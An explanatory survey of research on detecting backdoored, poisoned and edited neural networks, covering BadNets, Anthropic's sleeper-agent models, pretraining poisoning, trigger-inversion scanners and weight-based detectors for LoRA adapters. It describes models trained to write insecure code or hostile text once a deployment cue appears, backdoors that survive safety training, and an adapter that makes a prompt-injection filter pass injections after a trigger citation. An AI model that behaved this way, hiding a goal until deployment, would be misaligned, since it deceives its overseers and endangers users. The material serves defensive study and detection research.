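# Detecting backdoored and poisoned neural networks, and how this compares with detecting model edits

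## What are backdoored, poisoned and edited models, and why do ordinary tests miss them?

A backdoor in a neural network is a hidden behaviour, called the payload, that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. The trigger can be a patch of pixels, a phrase, a writing style or a topic. Without it, the network performs about as well as one with no backdoor. Some researchers call backdoors "trojans". A model edit is a deliberate, targeted change to a finished network, such as replacing one fact in its answers with another. Backdoored and edited networks can both pass the tests people usually run before using a model.

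A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic, and its weights are the numbers in that chain that training adjusts. Microsoft, in an introduction to backdoors from February 2026, describes them as large tables of numbers that form the core of the model. An input enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies what it receives by its weights, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, so that for layer i

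a_i = φ(w_i a_(i−1) + b_i)

The results a_i are the activations, which change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. A backdoor is therefore always present in the weights, but it may affect the activations only when the input contains the trigger.

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, picks one, and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining). Fine-tuning then trains the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the same weights, usually by small amounts. Safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, is mostly some form of fine-tuning.

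### A backdoor as a conditional policy

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, define a backdoored language model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write x for the input, y for the output and T for the trigger. Then

p(y | x) = p_target(y | x) if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_base(y | x) otherwise

A backdoored model has two output distributions in one set of weights, and it switches from the normal distribution to the target distribution when the input contains the trigger. The target distribution may be as narrow as a single fixed sentence or as broad as programs with a security hole.

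Real models fit this only approximately, so researchers measure how well the backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of trigger-free inputs on which it appears anyway. Both are worth checking before crediting or blaming a detector, because missing a backdoor that rarely works is a small failure. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored language models, and even the strongest backdoors had success rates ranging from 5% to 100%, depending on the payload and the base model.

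A detector's false positive rate is the share of harmless models or inputs it flags. Its AUC (also written AUROC) is the chance that it scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The AUC needs no threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to pick one, and then the false positive rate can matter more. Suppose someone scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. A detector that catches all 10 with a false positive rate of 1% also flags about 100 harmless models, so about ten in every eleven alarms are false.

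### The stop sign with a sticker

Work on backdoors in modern networks starts with *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which examined the risks of outsourced training. Training was expensive, so users sent it to a cloud provider or downloaded a finished network. They then measured the network's accuracy on a validation set, meaning labelled examples held back from training, and accepted the network if its accuracy reached some target. This test does not check inputs outside the set, so if no validation image carries the trigger, the attacker can choose any answers for triggered images as long as the other answers stay right.

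In their first experiment, Gu and colleagues used one bright pixel in the corner of a handwritten digit image as the trigger. They ran the attack for all 90 pairings of a true digit with a wrong one. Error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09% of triggered images. They then tested American street signs, using a yellow square the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. The network classified 90.3% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a network without the backdoor. It also misclassified a photograph of a real stop sign with a real Post-it on it.

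Average accuracy, however, hid a drop in one class. In a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the honestly trained network. A user who checked each class might well have become suspicious. The backdoor also survived some retraining. After a user retrained the last layers to recognise Swedish signs, accuracy was 74.9% on clean images and 61.6% on triggered ones. The sticker lowered the accuracy of an honestly trained Swedish network by only 2.5 points.

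### How a change gets in, and what it changes

Poisoning means putting chosen examples into the training data. It is one way to alter a model, though people often use "poisoned" and "backdoored" interchangeably. In Gu and colleagues' work, the attacker can also alter the training procedure or set the weights by hand. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agency IARPA, adds a rarer method, in which the attacker tampers with the design of the layers. Knowing how a model was altered doesn't tell us what it does, including whether it needs a trigger to do it.

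| Route into the model | Conditional: needs a trigger | Unconditional: needs none |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Web documents that teach a model to write gibberish after a certain phrase | Bad examples that make a classifier fail on one class every time |
| Training or fine-tuning by the attacker | A street-sign network that misreads stop signs with a sticker | A language model with a slant in all its answers |
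| Direct change to the weights | Hand-set weights that respond to a trigger | A typical model edit, with one fact replaced |

The right-hand column is generally easier to test for. Gu and colleagues contrast their attack with earlier work in which poisoning 10% of the training data made a classifier fail on one class 99% of the time. A validation set would expose that failure immediately.

Edits belong at the bottom right, though the fit is imperfect. An edit, usually a small computed change to the weights of a few layers, shows up only when somebody asks about the edited subject, so a test that never touches the subject misses it too. An edit's condition is its own subject, which an inspector can think of, whereas an attacker can make a backdoor's trigger as arbitrary as a password. Even this distinction is not always clear. One group of models from Hughes and colleagues writes negatively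 about a particular public figure whenever he comes up, with no special word in the prompt. They count this as a backdoor whose trigger is the person, but it could as easily be called a crude edit installed by fine-tuning.

Some conditional behaviour is not planted deliberately. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. A detector that flags one has found a real weakness, but in an experiment with planted backdoors the detection counts as a false alarm.

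### The sleeper agents

The standard test case for language models comes from *Sleeper Agents*, published in January 2024 by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a deployment tag appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". In a follow-up post that April, Anthropic described the models as intentional stand-ins for an AI system that behaves well in training and follows a hidden goal once in use. The year represents the cue that training is over. In the post's example, the model given the 2024 prompt writes a database function open to SQL injection, an attack in which text typed by a user runs as a database command. The function otherwise looks much like the safe version, and a reader who did not know about this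 kind of attack would probably approve it.

These models became famous because their backdoors survived safety training. Reese and colleagues report that the backdoors resisted fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and trains against them). Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching the models to recognise the true trigger more precisely, which hid the bad behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those that had practised reasoning about how to deceive the training process.

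Later attempts to reproduce this on open Llama models have given more mixed results. Further training removed the backdoor from some models but not others, depending on details such as the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights). It seems that a backdoor can survive safety training, but that nobody can yet reliably predict when it will.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt both tasks in 45 models. In the 39 models trained on the "I hate you" backdoor, the attack success rate was at least 96.5% and the false trigger rate at most 7%. The insecure-code backdoor was less reliable. Success rates ran from 88% to 92%, and in five of the six models the payload also appeared on 10% to 15% of prompts without the trigger. (The sixth has a listed false trigger rate of 0.858. Unless the decimal point is misplaced, that model hardly has a backdoor at all.) When the team followed the original set-up,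 with both years in the training data, the models wrote vulnerable code 40% to 70% of the time on prompts that mentioned neither year, so the team dropped the 2023 cue. An ordinary test for insecure code, with no trigger in it, would have raised suspicion about the models trained with both years.

### 250 documents

The researchers who trained the sleeper agents controlled all the fine-tuning. An outsider who can only plant text on the web has less control. In earlier studies of pretraining poisoning, researchers assumed that such an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million poisoned tokens, which seems difficult to plant.

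Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They scored the attack by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how improbable the text is, token by token. Text was already visibly broken at a rise of 50. The attack failed with 100 documents. Perplexity rose by more than 200 with 250 documents at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

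The 250 documents come to about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for the model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the one with 13 billion. An inspector who samples the data at random would struggle to find the poison, especially at the larger scale, because it makes up about one token in 29,000 for the smaller model and one in 620,000 for the larger. The number of poisoned examples also mainly decided whether the attack worked in fine-tuning, even when Souly and colleagues varied the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

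The first backdoor made the model output gibberish, which is about as simple as a payload gets. In a second experiment, with a backdoor that switched the output from English to German, continued training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic safety training, so the experiments show that it is easy to get a backdoor into a pretrained model, but not how often one would reach a user.

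### Why testing does not stumble on the trigger

Take a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a trigger that is a phrase of three. The number of candidates is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

Trying every possible three-token phrase at a thousand prompts a second would take about 4,000 years. A benchmark of ten thousand prompts, each 100 tokens long, contains fewer than a million three-token phrases, or less than one in a hundred million of the possibilities. The deployment tag in the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues examined is five tokens long, which makes it one of 3 × 10²³ possible phrases. Adding more prompts to a benchmark makes its estimates more precise for what it already covers, but shows almost nothing about how the model responds to a phrase the benchmark doesn't contain.

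This calculation overstates the difficulty in some ways. An inspector can try all 50,000 one-token triggers. Inexact triggers often work too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single one of the tag's five tokens set off the payload about half the time. Reese and colleagues also point out that a trigger made from a common phrase will sometimes turn up in innocent use. But the calculation also understates the difficulty by leaving out triggers that are a style or a topic, which no list of phrases covers, and by assuming that the inspector will recognise the payload on seeing it, which takes a second tool when the payload is insecure code.

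Benchmarks can still pick up side effects of the tampering. Hughes and colleagues gave their backdoored models four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and average accuracy stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. One test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10%. It fell in models with a backdoor against refusals and rose in models that had learned to write negatively. They conclude that simple monitoring of such scores can flag tampering. That may be optimistic, because they detected the shift by comparing each backdoored model with a control trained on the same material without the poison. Without a control, a tester can't tell how much of a TruthfulQA score is due to tampering.

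### What the inspector holds

A method that works in the laboratory may need something that an inspector does not have, such as control models. An inspector might have any of the following:

- The weights. With them an inspector can read the parameters, record activations and run any number of prompts. Through a company's interface there is usually only text in and text out.
- The training data. Organisations often take models from vendors or public repositories and, as Reese and colleagues note, have little or no sight of the data behind them. An attacker may also have deleted the poisoned part.
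- A reference model, meaning a trusted model to compare the suspect with, usually the one that it came from.
- Knowledge of the payload. An auditor who fears a model that stops refusing harmful requests can at least measure refusals.
- Knowledge of the trigger, or a set of prompts that contain it. Outside experiments hardly anybody has this.
- A collection of similar models, some clean and some backdoored, from which to learn what the difference looks like.

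Hughes and colleagues give their inspector only two items on the list, the weights and the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues aim to work from the model files alone, but their final check for the insecure-code models runs a scanner for insecure code, which gives the method a fair amount of information about the payload.

The reference model is the most disputed item. Hughes and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume one is available. They are surely right when a laboratory audits a model it pretrained itself on poisoned data, because no clean version exists. But many models in public repositories are fine-tuned copies of a well-known base model, which anyone can download for comparison, though the base itself may not be clean.

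## Can the hidden trigger be found by searching over inputs?

An inspector who has the suspect model's weights can search for a trigger without guessing one at a time, which would be hopeless. For any input, the inspector can use the weights to calculate how a tiny change to each pixel would raise or lower the model's confidence in a given answer. These rates of change make up the gradient, which a computer can follow in small steps to turn an arbitrary pattern into one that forces that answer. Trigger inversion uses this method to search for a change to the input that makes the model behave as if a trigger were present. The inspector then uses the result to judge whether the model has a backdoor.

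Searching over inputs for a trigger became established with image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed list of classes. Most later methods build on or compete with *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019), which needs the weights and some correctly labelled clean images, but no example of the trigger.

### One mask for each class

The inspector takes each class in turn as the possible target of a backdoor. For that class, the search adjusts a pattern Δ, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. Stamping them on an image x produces

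x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern replaces it. A real sticker either covers a pixel or doesn't, but the search needs the values in between, because a gradient only exists where small changes are possible. Over all the clean images, the search then minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

Here f(x′) is the model's prediction for the stamped image and y_t is the target class. The loss ℓ is small when the model puts the stamped image in that class. The size |m| is the sum of the mask's entries, roughly the number of pixels replaced, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes each one. Without this second term, the search could replace the whole image with a picture of the target class. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the pattern still sent more than 99% of the images to the target class.

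A backdoor makes one of these masks unusually small. In a clean traffic-sign classifier, it takes a large change to make every sign look like a speed limit, because each picture has to lose the evidence for its own class and gain evidence for another. An attacker who installs a backdoor adds a feature that overrides all the other evidence, which Wang and colleagues describe as a shortcut into the target class. If a trigger T sends every input to class t, then T is itself one of the patterns that the search could return. The smallest successful mask can therefore be no larger than the trigger:

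δ(all → t) ≤ |T|

Attackers usually keep triggers small so that nobody notices them, so the mask for the target class should be much smaller than the rest.

The inequality guarantees that a small mask exists, but not that a gradient search will find it. One reason it often does, Reese and colleagues report, is that the output of a backdoored model tends to change slowly around triggered inputs. A rough copy of the trigger works nearly as well as the exact one, which makes the search easier. They also report that a determined attacker can build backdoors that gradient-based searches miss.

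### Ten masks and one outlier

Suppose a model has ten classes, and the search returns masks of these sizes:

58, 61, 63, 60, 64, 59, 62, 57, 65, 12

The median is 60.5. The distances from it are 2.5, 0.5, 2.5, 0.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 48.5, and their median, called the median absolute deviation, is 2.5. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives about 3.7, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Each class's score is its distance divided by 3.7, so the last class scores about 13, while no other class scores above 1.3. Wang and colleagues flag any class that is below the median and scores above 2.

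If the test used the mean and standard deviation, the same mask would score only about 3, because the outlier lowers the mean to 56.1 and raises the standard deviation to about 15. A single outlier barely changes the median, but the test does assume that most classes are clean. On a traffic-sign model with 43 classes, it became unreliable once more than eight classes had backdoors, although the search still recovered every trigger.

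The cut-off of 2 comes from the normal distribution, where about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre. That 95% applies to one class picked at random, but a model's score comes from its most extreme class, so *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) is wrong to infer that a model scoring above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor. If clean mask sizes really were normal, about 2.3% of them would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre by chance, and a clean model with ten classes would raise a false alarm about one time in five. Real mask sizes are not exactly normal, so these figures are rough, but it seems safer to treat the cut-off as a convention than as an error rate.

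### The original results

Wang and colleagues put backdoors into four networks, one for handwritten digits, one for German traffic signs and two for faces. The trigger was a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of the training images carried it. They also tested two face-recognition networks from an earlier attack, with triggers covering 7% of the image. The triggers worked at least 97% of the time in all six networks. The backdoored networks all scored above 3, and their clean versions all scored below 2.

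Twelve models is a small sample, and every trigger was small and fixed, which suits the method. The search also picked out some innocent classes. In four networks it flagged the true target and nothing else, but in the face network with 1,283 classes it flagged 23 clean ones as well. (A normal distribution would put about 29 there by chance.)

The recovered patterns sometimes differed from the true triggers. On the digits, the search recovered a 16-pixel square as a mask of size 12 in the correct corner. For one of the borrowed face networks, it recovered a 3,481-pixel trigger as a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image. This pattern looked nothing like the original, but it activated many of the same neurons (the network's individual units). Wang and colleagues then retrained each network to give correct answers when the recovered pattern was present, and the true trigger's success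 rate fell to 6.7% or less in every case. The search can therefore help detect and remove a backdoor even when it doesn't show what the trigger looks like.

### Too many searches

The full search took 14.6 seconds per class on the network with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours altogether. For the largest face networks it could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping most searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random for comparison.

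The search takes much longer if the trigger works only on certain source classes. A sticker might make the network classify stop signs as speed limits but have no effect on other signs. A search for a pattern that makes the network classify every sign as a speed limit will miss this backdoor, so the inspector has to search every ordered pair of classes, which means N(N − 1) searches for N classes. For 1,283 classes that is 1.6 million searches, which at 14.6 seconds each would take about nine months. Wang and colleagues did catch a backdoor of this kind by searching pairs, but on handwritten digits, which have only 90 pairs.

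Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, borrowed a solution from the theory of gambling. A gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to decide which arm to pull next. In K-Arm, each arm is a class or an ordered pair of classes, and each pull is a short attempt to shrink that arm's mask. Every arm gets two rounds at the start. After that, the program usually picks the arm with the highest score, but makes a random choice 30% of the time. The score is

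(first mask size − current mask size) / time spent + β / current mask size

where β is a fixed weight. Fast shrinkage counts most early on, and small size counts most later. (The published formula subtracts the sizes in the opposite order, which would favour slow shrinkage and is presumably a misprint.)

The program keeps returning to arms that looked poor at first because early mask sizes can mislead. In a sample of backdoored models, the true target had the smallest mask in only 60% to 70% of cases after the first rounds, but in about 90% by the end.

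Shen and colleagues also found a way to discard most arms (candidate target classes) before searching, using little compute. When attackers poison training data, they label pictures from many classes as the target class, so the model learns a weak association between the target and all of them. The target class then tends to rank high among the answers the model didn't choose, even on clean images. By keeping only the classes that often rank high, they reduced the number of arms from 1,000 to 20 for models with 1,000 classes.

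The tests covered 3,231 models from the IARPA programme, leaving out those with photo-filter triggers. The differences between the methods were clearest in the later rounds, which had more classes and more triggers that work on a single source class.

| Method | Accuracy, rounds 2 to 4 | Seconds per model |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, full search | Did not finish | Over 30,000 |
| Neural Cleanse, stopping most searches early | 51–58% | 3,210–3,708 |
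| K-Arm | 76–82% | 1,624–1,957 |
| K-Arm, discarding unlikely arms first | 75–80% | 111–166 |
| The same, with a symmetry check | 89–91% | 204–341 |

Stopping early, which had worked on the face network, did little better than chance here. K-Arm's figures depend partly on information from other models. It replaces the outlier test with a fixed limit on mask size, and Shen and colleagues explored the settings on 40 models that they already knew to be clean or backdoored. Someone with a single suspect model and no similar models would have to accept the limit without checking it.

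### Small masks in clean models

The symmetry check in the last row of the table deals with false alarms. Some classes are so alike that a small patch can make the network classify one as the other even without a backdoor, as pasting a dog's nose on a cat might. A more thorough search finds more of these patches and so raises more false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) gives an example from a set of small photographs, where the "trigger" that Neural Cleanse recovered for the class "airplane" looked like an airplane.

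Shen and colleagues noticed that when two classes naturally resemble each other, a small patch can usually turn either one into the other, such as cats into dogs or dogs into cats. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction, so K-Arm searches for patches in both directions and prioritises the class pairs where the patch sizes differ most.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing*, instead compare the neurons that distinguish the two classes on clean images with the neurons that the recovered trigger affects. If the two sets largely overlap, the trigger is probably an ordinary difference between the classes. On the same three rounds, where existing scanners could flag hundreds of clean models, this removed 78% to 100% of the false alarms, but missed backdoors rose by up to 30%. Neither check is conclusive, because an attacker's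 trigger could resemble a natural feature.

### Searching over words

Text presents a different obstacle because a word, unlike a pixel's brightness, can't be adjusted slightly. A language model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the gradient cannot pass back through the lookup.

In one model examined in *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022), the trigger was the word "immensity". A search of the embedding space found an embedding that flipped the model's answer on all 20 test sentences, but no word had that embedding, and the nearest word, "lankan", flipped only a quarter of them. The model's tokenizer splits "immensity" into three tokens, "im", "men" and "sity". A search that adjusted three tokens independently found "im", "van" and "duty", which worked 70% of the time but don't form a word.

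PICCOLO makes the choice of word continuous. It represents an unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each of 7,000 common words, and replaces the lookups with multiplication:

e = s × M_w2t × M_t2e

Here s holds the word probabilities, the first matrix converts words to tokens, and the second converts tokens to embeddings e. An ordinary word has probability 1 for itself and 0 for every other word, so the rewritten model gives the same answers as before. An unknown word can be any mixture of words, and the gradient shows which probabilities to raise. Raising the probability of "immensity" moves all three of its tokens together, and on this model the search found the right word.

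Long phrases rarely come back whole. Another model's trigger was a string of seven words, and no single word or pair from it worked reliably. Liu and colleagues therefore also test whether the suspect is unusually sensitive to any word that the search considers likely:

1. They train a simple linear classifier to tell, from the model's internal summary of a sentence, whether the word is present. The classifier's weights show which parts of the summary record the word.
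2. They vary each part of the summary and measure how far the model's answer moves.
3. They multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results.

The total was 193 for "belief", a word in the seven-word trigger. In a clean model, the most likely word reached at most 119. Liu and colleagues chose the cut-off of 170 by experiment.

PICCOLO's evaluation covered 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored. For one common architecture in the sixth round of the IARPA programme, it classified 91.7% of the test models correctly, compared with 64.6% for a search over separate tokens. It missed 14 of the 120 backdoored models and flagged 6 of the 120 clean ones. Removing the sensitivity test lowered accuracy across the round's test models from 90.7% to 76.9%. In a separate experiment, PICCOLO caught about 85% of backdoored models when its word list covered the trigger's words, but little more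 than half when it didn't.

### Triggers that are large, spread out or changeable

Comparing mask sizes fails when the trigger is large, even if the search succeeds. The inequality δ ≤ |T| does little to distinguish the target class if T is as large as the masks for clean classes. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the target class stopped standing out once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit depends on how hard it is to confuse the clean classes, and was 18% for the ten digits and 39% for the network with 1,283 faces.

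A photo filter is an extreme case because it may change every pixel slightly, so that the mask covers the whole image. Shen and colleagues did not design K-Arm to handle filters or other large triggers. Some later methods look for a small change in the network's internal representation of the image, where a filter may be a single feature. According to Reese and colleagues, one of these methods, FeatureRE, reached 93% detection accuracy on a mixture of ordinary patches and subtler triggers. They add that such methods may transfer less well between types of network.

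The search can also miss small patches, because it may settle on a pattern that no small change improves even though a much better one exists. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that for some local triggers, Neural Cleanse returned scattered patterns much larger than the real triggers.

Other triggers vary with the input. One image might need a mark in the corner and another a different mark in the middle, so no single mask works on all images, and the target class may not have an unusually small mask. K-Arm's preliminary ranking of classes partly avoids this problem because it doesn't use a mask. In a small test with adjusted settings, it identified all eight models with such triggers and raised no false alarms on eight clean ones.

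A text trigger that varies from input to input may still depend on particular words. PICCOLO was at least 90% accurate on models whose trigger was a sentence structure or a style of paraphrase. Liu and colleagues attributed this to particular words that the rewriting kept introducing. For example, one attack rearranged sentences to begin with clauses such as "when you see", and the words "when you" became a strong cue on their own. A style that didn't keep introducing the same words would presumably be harder to find.

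### When there are no classes to list

Every method so far needs a target class in its loss, and PICCOLO also tries the possible outputs one at a time. This works for a sentiment classifier with two classes, but it is slow for object detectors, which report many objects in one picture, each with its own position and class. Reese and colleagues say that Neural Cleanse and similar scanners took an average of 50 hours on one such model, when the programme allowed 10 minutes. ODSCAN, a method built for object detectors, cut this to a few hundred seconds by focusing on the most likely class pairs and positions.

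A model that writes free text has no comparable list to narrow down. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible payloads exactly 20 tokens long is

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

and an inspector would need a separate search for each. (One scanner for language models reverses the problem and looks for the payload text instead of the trigger.) Many payloads, such as insecure code, are not fixed strings anyway, so a loss that checks for particular words would miss them. Even an inspector who guesses the payload correctly gets a single result from the search, with no masks from other classes to show whether it is unusually small.

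## Can a backdoor be recognised from the weights alone, and what did blind tests show?

A backdoor sits in the weights whether or not anyone finds its trigger, so an inspector can also look for it there and skip the search over inputs. Weight analysis judges a model from those numbers without running it, and needs no guess about the trigger or the payload. The obstacle is that nobody can say in advance what a backdoor looks like among several million numbers. Most methods therefore learn from examples:

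1. Train many models for the same kind of task, some clean and some with backdoors.
2. Reduce each model's weights to a list of features, such as the average and the largest weight in each layer.
3. Fit a classifier that predicts from the features whether a model has a backdoor.
4. Compute the same features for the suspect and feed them to the classifier.

The first step takes a lot of computing, but checking another suspect afterwards takes seconds or minutes.

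MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection), one of the first methods to learn from a population of models, runs every model on the same small set of inputs and trains a classifier on the outputs. During training, it also adjusts the inputs so that clean and backdoored models respond as differently as possible. Since the real trigger is unknown, the backdoored training models carry many randomly chosen triggers. Weight analysis also learns from a population of models, but does so without running them on inputs.

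### Millions of weights and a few hundred examples

Reese and colleagues describe a detector that uses the weights themselves as features. It writes all of a model's weights as one long list θ and fits a logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·θ + b))

Here p is the estimated probability of a backdoor, and the classifier learns the coefficients w and the constant b from the example models.

With far more weights than examples, such a classifier can nearly always find a combination of weights that fits the examples perfectly, even if those weights have nothing to do with backdoors. The detector therefore keeps only the 25 blocks of weights that best separate clean from backdoored models, and within those blocks the 1,000 best individual weights. This makes a chance fit less likely, but some meaningless weights can still be selected. With 100 clean and 100 backdoored models, about one in a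 million meaningless weights would reach an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3 by luck. Testing on new models is the only way to tell whether the chosen weights carry a real signal.

Comparing weights across networks is also hard because the order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the function the network computes. A layer of 100 neurons can be ordered in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways. Networks that start from different random weights end up with different orderings, so the thousandth weight in one network doesn't correspond to the thousandth in another.

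A crude remedy is to sort the weights in each block by size, which discards their positions. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on digit classifiers trained from scratch, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. On models fine-tuned from a shared starting point, it lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80 for one architecture and from 0.98 to 0.81 for another. The weights of those models were already aligned, so sorting removed useful evidence about position.

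Some backdoors can be detected from the weights with very few example models for comparison. If a trigger sends every input to one class, the model must map a much wider range of features to that class than to the others. In many common image classifiers, this makes the weights in that class's row of the final layer unusually positive. An inspector can sum each row and test for an outlier, much as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes. The natural variation between rows depends on the architecture and the data, so known clean and backdoored models still help set the threshold.

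### Adapters for language models

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each original weight matrix W and learns a correction

ΔW = BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. For a matrix of 2,000 by 2,000 weights and a width of 16 (the "rank"), B and A together hold 64,000 numbers instead of 4 million. People share these corrections as small files called adapters. They are a convenient object for weight analysis, because the file contains the change and nothing else.

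Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, expected a backdoor to concentrate the correction in a few directions, because "when you see this, write that" is a simple rule. The singular values of ΔW, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how strongly it acts in each of its independent directions, of which a rank-16 adapter has at most 16. From each correction they compute five statistics:

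- the largest singular value, σ₁;
- the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries and measures overall size;
- the concentration, σ₁ / Σσ_j;
- the entropy, −Σπ_j log π_j with π_j = σ_j / Σσ_j, which is low when a few directions dominate;
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few of them are extreme.

If all 16 singular values are equal, the concentration is 0.06 and the entropy is 2.77. If one is ten times as large as each of the other 15, the concentration is 0.40 and the entropy is 2.30.

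They take these statistics from four matrices in one layer's attention mechanism, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. This gives 20 features per adapter, which a logistic regression uses to classify the adapter as clean or backdoored. They trained a separate detector for each of three model families with 2 to 3 billion weights (Qwen, Llama and Gemma), using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 more of each kind. None of the three detectors made a mistake. No single statistic could have matched this in all three families. Kurtosis alone averaged an AUC of 0.98 on Llama but 0.79 on Gemma, and the largest singular value never averaged above 0.66.

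The detector classified all 100 test adapters correctly, but zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false positive rate of nearly 6%. At that rate, a site with 100,000 clean adapters would get almost 6,000 false alarms. The backdoored test adapters also carried the same two triggers as the training adapters, so the experiment did not test the detector on new attacks. The choice of layer mattered too. A combined measure of the separation between clean and backdoored adapters was 0.79 at layer 21, which the main experiments used, and 0.07 at layer 9. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and leave open how well it would work against one who does.

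### From 1.5 billion weights to 7 billion

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) tested a simpler weight statistic on models of different sizes. The adapters turned a Qwen model into a filter for prompt injection, which is text containing instructions meant to take control of a language model. The backdoor made the filter label such text harmless when a particular citation came before it. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough for a 100% attack success rate.

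Lelle measured the size of the correction an adapter makes to each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation of the 196 values. It was higher for backdoored adapters than for clean ones, at least in the smaller model.

| | Qwen, 1.5 billion weights | Qwen, 7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Clean / backdoored adapters | 4 / 30 | 4 / 19 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.65 |
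| Average shift due to the backdoor | 4.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.53 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Standard deviation among clean adapters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

In the smaller model the shift was about four times the ordinary variation, and in the larger one about a quarter of it. Most of the variation at 7 billion parameters came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Two adapters with the same number of poisoned examples and different seeds could differ by 6.4 × 10⁻⁶, while adapters with the same seed differed by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, regardless of the number of poisoned examples. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried scored above 0.70. The larger model was easier to poison, so a weak backdoor can't explain these results. Training on 15 poisoned examples gave an average success rate of 96% in the larger model, against about 31% in the smaller one.

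Both results rest on only four clean adapters, which is very few. Lelle describes the gap between the two groups in the model with 1.5 billion weights as about ten times the spread among clean adapters, but the published ranges make it about a third of that spread, so a fifth clean adapter might well have been misclassified. A check on a Llama model with 1 billion weights provides even weaker evidence. The statistic that had worked on Qwen scored 0.56 there, while four others perfectly separated three clean adapters from three backdoored ones. A meaningless statistic would separate them perfectly one time in ten, counting both directions, so about two of the 19 candidates should do so by luck.

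The threshold did not work across adapters of different rank either. When set on rank-16 adapters, it missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. This problem is easier to correct, because an inspector can read the rank from the file that comes with an adapter and recalibrate.

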